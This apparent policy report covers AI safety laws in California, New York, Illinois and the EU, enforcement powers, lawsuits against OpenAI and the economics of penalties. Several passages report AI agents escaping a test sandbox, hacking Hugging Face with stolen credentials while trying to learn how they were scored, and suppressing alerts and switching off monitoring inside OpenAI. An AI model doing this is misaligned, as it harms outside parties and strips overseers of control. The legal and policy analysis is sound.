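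SB 53 lets developers decide what to put in their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. The law requires no specific test, and a large developer could comply with a framework that allows it to release a model it considers quite dangerous.

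Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so Austin would have classed the smaller developers' duties as advice rather than commands. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could train a frontier model, ignore these duties and owe no civil penalty under the Act.

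The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's database without injuring anyone, the developer would usually not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer to get around monitoring in a way that increased catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, describes unauthorised access to outside databases as a documented problem and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

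### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it, and objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That version repeats most of SB 53 word for word and has no ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York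 Amends the RAISE Act*.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still goes further than California's law in some ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. In New York, they must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the duties may grow without another vote in the legislature.

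New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts. The requirement differs from a licence because the office has no power to reject a model as unsafe. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, in addition to its share of the office's running costs.

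Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party of whether developers follow their frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

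Auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. They don't have to judge whether the framework is any good. A company could therefore pass easily by promising little and keeping those promises, while a more careful company that misses one of its many deadlines would have the lapse described in public.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). A developer is unlikely to keep separate safety procedures for each state, so it may well follow the strictest version of each duty nationwide. It would then follow Illinois's audit requirement and New York's requirement for a detailed framework.

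### Why the threshold is a number of operations

Legislators wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening every university laboratory, and they needed a test that companies could apply before finishing a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the case for using training compute as that test. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute increases, in patterns known as scaling laws. Practical abilities also tend to grow, though less predictably. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance improved sharply at around 2 × 10²² operations.

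Compute is also convenient to regulate. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it afterwards. A high threshold exempts most small organisations because reaching it costs millions of dollars. The same article recommends using the threshold as a filter for closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough measure of danger.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*). A company can contest its classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. California,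 by contrast, does not classify a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, whatever its capabilities.

The two laws also count operations differently. *Recital 111*, part of the EU Act's official explanation, includes compute used to generate artificial training data. California counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention generated data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. The European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would exceed California's threshold. The company could argue that SB 53 counts only the training operations and therefore does not apply.

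Legislators expected these thresholds to become outdated, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. The Commission can change the European threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes replacing the compute threshold with a test of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or on compute. A threshold based on training misses abilities that come from the compute a model uses while answering. The paper gives the example of two models OpenAI released around the time of the veto of SB 1047, which also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They were o1, which improved by "thinking" for longer before it answered,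 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

They also argue that the compute count will become harder to define. It may be unclear whether repeated work counts twice when engineers restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or whether a model's compute counts towards the next model if it designed that model's architecture. Companies near the threshold would have an incentive to choose whichever answer kept them under it, and regulators would have to spend their time checking the calculations.

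A test based on the company also suits many dangers better, because stolen research secrets or an employee who sabotages a safety system may have nothing to do with the properties of any one model. SB 53 is already partly based on the company, since its revenue test decides which companies have the heaviest duties and much of the framework it requires concerns how the company runs itself. But revenue matters only for a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A spending test would cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on many smaller models, and it would also cover the start-up with no revenue.

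Spending is also a flawed test, because a large technology company can make its AI budget look bigger or smaller by how it classifies engineers who also work on search or advertising. A small group that cheaply reproduced a dangerous capability would also fall below a spending threshold, just as it would fall below a compute threshold. Of the methods in these laws and proposals, only a power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, could cover such a group. The largest developers almost certainly meet any of the tests, so for them the choice of test matters much less than what the law then requires.

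### A company's own plan or the government's standard

Suppose SB 53 applies to Norwick, the imaginary company whose model gave novices enough help to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. If Norwick promised in its framework not to release such a model without particular safeguards, releasing it without them is a breach. If it promised only "mitigations appropriate to the risk", it can argue that a warning label is enough. Norwick can also replace the stricter promise with the vaguer one before release and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

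A duty to follow its own plan constrains a company most when it has written a precise plan and then wants to depart from it. Publishing the plan makes it harder to change quietly, because employees, customers and journalists can compare versions. But the law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague from the start, since the state can penalise the company for breaking any precise promise.

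A standard set by government would bind Norwick whatever its plan said. SB 1047 and New York's first bill contained broad standards of this kind, but neither survived. The approach that replaced them, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. A test written into law today might soon be obsolete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify anything, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly answers this objection, but not until 2028.

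The EU's approach is in between. A company writes its own framework, but it must mitigate systemic risk regardless of what the framework contains, and the Commission can decide that the company has done too little.

The Chinese government sets much more of the standard itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review a chatbot before it opens to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refused at least 95% of those it should refuse. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

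This test is far more definite than anything in SB 53, and a company that fails it cannot lawfully offer its model to the public in China. But much of the test concerns political and other prohibited content. The Measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model capable of serious cyberattacks and use it internally without filing. The American laws at least require large developers to explain how they manage internal use.

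### What developers have done differently

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and said they were making publication compulsory because reporting was inconsistent. New York's legislators made the same point in their law. Companies already published system cards with their models too, and under SB 53 a developer can use a system card as its transparency report if it contains the required information. The publication of either document is therefore not good evidence that the law changed what a leading developer did.

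There are signs that the statutes have had a smaller effect. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks became more complete as the deadlines approached. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its older voluntary policy. The separate framework shows that Anthropic responded to the law, but having two documents also lets a developer promise more in the voluntary one than it is legally bound to do.

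The duties new in 2026 are more likely to have changed conduct, especially the regular summaries on internal use and the compulsory incident reports. California exempts both from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incidents only from January 2027. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Until then, the public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

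OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The refusals are more informative than the signatures, because a company has little reason to refuse a code that requires nothing new of it. Meta's refusal suggests that it expected the Code to burden it, though perhaps more on copyright than on safety. Meta had already said in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU a model that handled images as well as text, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Withholding a model from one market would be evidence of a real constraint, but Meta's main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' personal data for training, which the EU regulates under a different law.

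The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against such models acting contrary to their developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI could have disputed the meaning of a government standard too, but because it wrote this framework itself, it could also change the wording before its next release.

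## How regulators and courts enforce the rules

Only California's attorney general may sue for penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project, a watchdog, can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but cannot get a ruling. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's second accusation, made in September 2026, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. A complaint like this leads to a binding order only if an official takes up the case, obtains the company's records and shows that they prove a breach. The European Commission can do all of this and issue the order itself, while an American state's attorney general has to persuade a judge to issue it.

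### How the AI Office builds a case

The AI Office's main powers come from four articles of the AI Act. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and other information by a set deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets officials evaluate the model. They can also evaluate it to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. They can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

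Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores such a request, refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the safety duties.

Suppose the AI Office hears about the test in which Norwick's model helped novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It asks for the results, and Norwick sends a reassuring summary. Officials then request access to the model and hire a laboratory to repeat the test. If the results raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request safeguards. If Norwick offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Norwick its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Norwick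 can later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Norwick can keep selling the model throughout this process unless the Commission restricts it under Article 93.

Actual cases are still at the beginning of this process. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the office "very cooperative" before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By early December, it had apparently not announced any fines or ordered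 any model off the market.

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff for this work when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Outside experts can help, but the unit's staff must still decide what those experts should test and whether the results justify action. National regulators can't take on this work because the Act lets only the Commission supervise general-purpose models. Many of them are also behind schedule with their own part of the Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

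The office relies heavily on outside reports to decide what to investigate. It has opened a complaints channel for the public, another for companies that build on a developer's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. In the same Yicai report, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned of the summer's most serious AI incident from a company's blog post.

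### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, which can carry out long tasks without human direction, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. About 700 agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test. The evaluator METR, which investigated separately, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

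The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). These changes came before California announced an investigation in September, so a court order cannot explain them. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and the engineers' own alarm each could.

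### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's business and the foundation behind it on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, they could escape. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, and that in the weeks before the attack the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that agents later obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

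The first legal claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the health, property or comfort of a whole community. Lawyers have traditionally used it against polluted rivers and blocked roads. Bonta argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed other people's use of their own computers, and that the company's way of testing models threatens everyone in California who has a device connected to the internet.

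The second claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The alleged unlawful practice is the nuisance, and the alleged unfair practice is developing powerful models without matching safeguards. The alleged fraud includes OpenAI's public assurances about safety and, more unusually, the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials. The theory about credentials would make OpenAI responsible for deception by its software even if no employee knew about it. A judge could reject that theory and still find the assurances misleading.

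Part of the case concerns incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The numbers do not show how serious the others were, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that broke into a hospital. The state served a subpoena on 30 September to find out. It says that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the investigation.

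California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained unlawfully, and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court found that two defendants each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could instead count every misleading statement that reached a customer, which could make the total much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

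OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. It also said it had cooperated with Bonta's office. A problem shared by other developers may help OpenAI argue that it followed normal industry practice, but it could equally suggest that the whole industry is careless. No court has ruled on any of this.

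### Why the state used older law

SB 53, California's first law on frontier AI safety, seems to play no direct part in the state's first lawsuit over AI agents that escaped their developer's control. The heading of the complaint lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), which summarizes the state's claims on the forum LessWrong, lists no claim under SB 53 either.

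The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident is the most likely reason. Three of the four incident categories in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage came anywhere near the law's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category covers a model dangerously deceiving its developer, but excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could argue that its agents exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone at the company. The state could answer that the exception for evaluations does not apply, because the agents were supposed to attack a practice target and had no permission to go beyond it. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident, or whether the New York and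 Illinois laws, which use the same definition, would require it.

California might still have had other claims under SB 53, which penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. But an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework, and the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so the state would have had to show that the alleged failures fell within SB 53's definitions before it could argue about whether the tests were safe. SB 53's penalties section also provides only for monetary penalties, while the older laws expressly allow a judge to order changes.

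California's vetoed SB 1047 would have fitted the incident better than SB 53, the narrower law that passed. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

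Older law can cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, which is useful for something as new as AI agents, but nobody can tell a developer in advance exactly what that law requires. Hart's puzzled man, who wants to comply and needs to know how, would learn very little from a nuisance statute about how to isolate an AI model. Courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California judge used it in 2014 to make three companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids.

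### Other states, private plaintiffs and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which could matter to him even if OpenAI could easily afford to pay.

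Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The main accusation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harming users, including children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice or failed to discourage suicide. They also mention the escaped agents, mostly as evidence that OpenAI misled its customers, though Iowa's suit has a separate count on agent testing. California's suit is mainly about people whose computers OpenAI's agents might attack, whether or not they have used ChatGPT.

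Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims as Florida's. OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Kansas, and a judge in one state could order a change that another considers unnecessary. The duplication is expensive, but it makes enforcement depend less on any one official's judgement or budget. It also gives OpenAI a reason to seek a single settlement with all the states.

Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen suits over harm to individuals, and California's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November on behalf of four nonprofit groups, is broader and asks a California court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to change their practices. It cites an attempt to hack a university's digital library,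 unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state does not, so Bonta's case may survive even if the nonprofits' case fails at the start.

The federal government is at an earlier stage. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. A subpoena orders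 someone to provide evidence and does not mean that anyone has broken the law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

One private lawsuit against a frontier developer has already ended in a large payment, but it concerned copyright, not safety. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The first $300 million was due within days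 of the judge's preliminary approval. The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain its models or withdraw them.

The authors who sued Anthropic had two advantages that California lacks. They could prove which books Anthropic had downloaded by comparing its files with a list. Copyright law also sets damages of up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully, while no statute sets damages for an AI agent that escapes. Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of about $72 billion, which gave it a strong reason to avoid the trial.

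The table shows how far each of these actions had gone by early December 2026.

| Action | Begun | Stage reached | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's requests to model providers | 24 August 2026 | Gathering information | None |
| FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Demands for documents and testimony | None |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | 1 June and 14 October 2026 | Unproved allegations | None |
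| Four nonprofits v. five developers | 12 November 2026 | Unproved allegations | None |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Unproved allegations | None |
| Authors v. Anthropic | August 2024 | Settlement | At least $300 million of $1.5 billion |

### Evidence that only the company has

Officials learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim noticed it and the developer published an account. If an agent escaped and did nothing visible, the evidence would be mainly in its developer's records. The developer decides what to record and which events count as incidents, and it is usually the first to know whether there is anything to investigate.

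Even the developer may not know about an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it. A duty to report within 15 days is of little use if the company hasn't noticed the incident, and if its monitoring fails, the evidence may never exist. According to Johnson, METR testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Boone says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

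If a company withholds evidence, the AI Office can fine it for an incomplete answer. Bonta has to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, or he can sue, which gives him much wider powers to demand documents and question witnesses. His suit may be valuable even if he loses at trial, because it could reveal details of the incidents that OpenAI has not disclosed. But companies often obtain orders to keep such evidence confidential, and an early settlement could end the process before much of it comes out.

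Enforcement also requires people who can understand the technical evidence. California's complaint names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, but it takes engineers who have built similar systems to work out what 700 agents did over two and a half days and whether a reasonable developer would have stopped them. Most of those engineers work for frontier developers, which can pay far more than a government. The state and OpenAI can both hire expert witnesses, so the judge may have to choose between two technical accounts without being able to check either.

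### What an injunction adds

Lawsuits like California's can take many years. The state sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeal was not decided until 2022. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million, about a quarter of what the trial judge had ordered. Anthropic's copyright case settled faster, in 13 months, but that is still long enough for a developer to release several new models.

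The main way around this delay is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make within weeks or months, before trial. In a reply to Vinyas, Garrett Baker doubts that California's suit will move fast enough to have any effect without one. The state would have an advantage over a private plaintiff in seeking one. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of California's Supreme Court, if a public body is reasonably likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could overcome the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, which a company in a close race might be able to show if the order stopped its research.

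A fine leaves the developer free to decide what to do next, but an injunction can bar OpenAI from running hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet, and it applies before the next test. An injunction can also give outsiders access to a company's work. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government in 2002, the court's order created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect the company's source code. A similar committee could give a judge the expertise the court lacks. Some of the other states are asking for much more than this, and their requests are more specific than California's. According to Vinyas, their demands range from disclosing incidents to a halt on evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

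A court can punish a company for disobeying an injunction only if the order makes clear what the company must do. An order to "test your models safely" would leave the parties arguing about what is safe. A more detailed order may list precautions that suit the models of 2026 but are useless a year later. The judge can amend it, but each amendment takes time and gives the company another chance to object.

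The penalty for breaking an injunction is also fairly low. The Unfair Competition Law sets it at up to $6,000 per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a year of defiance could cost about $2.2 million. Contempt of court is the more serious threat, because a judge can jail a person who is able to do what the order requires but refuses. This is Holmes's exception, in which the bad man cannot simply pay and carry on.

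Before making a permanent order, the judge will ask whether the conduct is likely to happen again, because California courts do not issue injunctions merely to punish the past. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards it announced in August leave nothing to fix. Bonta can reply that OpenAI reported the agents that switched off its monitoring in October, after it had promised those safeguards. The requirement gives defendants a good reason to improve their practices while a case is pending, even if no judge ever orders them to.

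## When a penalty is large enough to change a decision

Norwick's managers compared their $600 million gain with a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In a 1968 essay, the economist Gary Becker proposed that lawbreakers think in roughly this way, offending if they expect to be better off than if they spent the same time and money on something else. The essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), applies this idea to tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, and is now the standard starting point for working out how large a penalty needs to be.

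### The break-even penalty

Suppose a developer gains an amount G by breaking a rule, and there is a probability p that it will have to pay a penalty F. If the state punishes it, it ends up with G − F, and otherwise it keeps G. Its average result is p(G − F) + (1 − p)G, which simplifies to G − pF. Breaking the rule loses money on average if

p × F > G.

This condition applies to a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average result. A company that dislikes risk will comply at a somewhat lower penalty, and one that likes risk will comply only at a higher one.

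In another invented case, Norwick would gain $500 million by releasing its next model before finishing the tests that the law requires. Its lawyers put the chance of punishment at 20%. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, the penalty must be more than $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion. A delay in payment raises this figure. If Norwick would pay three years after the release and can earn 10% a year on its money until then, it could cover a $2.5 billion penalty by setting aside about $1.9 billion today. To have the same effect as an immediate payment of $2.5 billion, the penalty would have to be $2.5 billion × 1.1³, or about $3.3 billion.

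Norwick may also lose customers, even if no court punishes it. Say there is a 50% chance that the public learns about the skipped tests, and that losing customers would then cost the company $600 million in profit. The expected loss is $300 million, so the legal penalty only has to cancel the other $200 million of the gain. A $1 billion penalty would be enough if Norwick had to pay immediately, but it would have to be about $1.3 billion if payment came three years later.

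Personal liability is harder to put into the formula. A corporate fine comes out of the shareholders' money, while the executives who approved the release may already have collected their bonuses. In theory, it makes no difference whether the state fines the company or the executives, because the company can adjust their pay to shift the cost back. But hardly any executive could pay a billion-dollar fine, and a company cannot take over an executive's prison sentence. An executive might give up a $10 million bonus to avoid even a small chance of prison.

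For a risk-neutral company, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker pointed out that the cheapest policy against such offenders would therefore be a tiny chance of an enormous penalty, because investigators are expensive and higher fines cost the state almost nothing. But he also suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A regulator with a few dozen staff might like to rely on rare but enormous penalties, but the AI statutes don't allow them.

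### Penalties and revenue

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If punishment were certain, a court would have to find at least 500 violations for the penalties to offset a $500 million gain. At a 20% chance of punishment, the court would have to find at least 2,500.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day. The table shows how long the company would take, at this rate, to bring in revenue equal to each penalty.

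| Payment | Amount | Time at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's and Illinois's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU maximum, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU maximum, based on projected 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
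| Break-even penalty in the Norwick example | $3.3 billion | 18 days |

The two European figures differ so much because the EU calculates its 3% maximum from the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, *We must pay Google the difference*, 2026), so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine will rise elevenfold on 1 January 2027.

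This assumes that the relevant year is the one before the Commission's decision, as it is in EU competition cases. If so, a slow investigation can help the regulator. As long as a developer's turnover grows faster than the 10% it could earn on its money, delay raises the present value of the maximum fine. But this may not frighten the developer's managers much when they approve a release, since they have to guess the company's turnover several years ahead.

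Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how much the company gains from that breach, whatever the company's size, so comparing fines with revenue can make them look weaker than they are. A developer gains very little by withholding a report that staff have already written, so even a $1 million fine is probably enough to make a careful company publish it on time. A company could gain much more by hiding an embarrassing incident.

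Delaying a release costs even more. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10% (an invented figure), each day of delay would cost it about $18.5 million in revenue, and 27 days would cost about $500 million. Some customers might also switch permanently to a rival. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that holding a model back for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

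### Giving back the profits, and losing a market

California wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its allegedly unlawful conduct. On its own, this deters very little. If Norwick has a 20% chance of having to return its $500 million, the expected cost is $100 million, and it still comes out $400 million ahead on average. At worst, it ends up where it started. Surrendering profits removes the incentive to break a rule only if detection is certain and payment is prompt. At a 20% chance of paying, removing Norwick's incentive would take a further penalty of more than $2 billion on top of the $500 million, even with no delay.

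Courts also have to work out which profits came from the breach. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, so a court might find no profits to take, even if an early release had increased the company's market share and valuation.

Losing a market can cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose that 15% of Anthropic's sales came from the EU (another invented figure). If the Commission kept all of Anthropic's models off the EU market for three months, the company would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue, more than 18 times the maximum fine for 2026. The loss would begin immediately and keep growing until the company complied. Other companies can also exclude a developer from a market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

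Investors could impose the largest loss. According to press reports, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for its stock market listing. A 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion to $20 billion, many times more than any fine in the table. But shareholders react to how they expect an incident to affect future profits, so they may not care about a breach that harms only outsiders.

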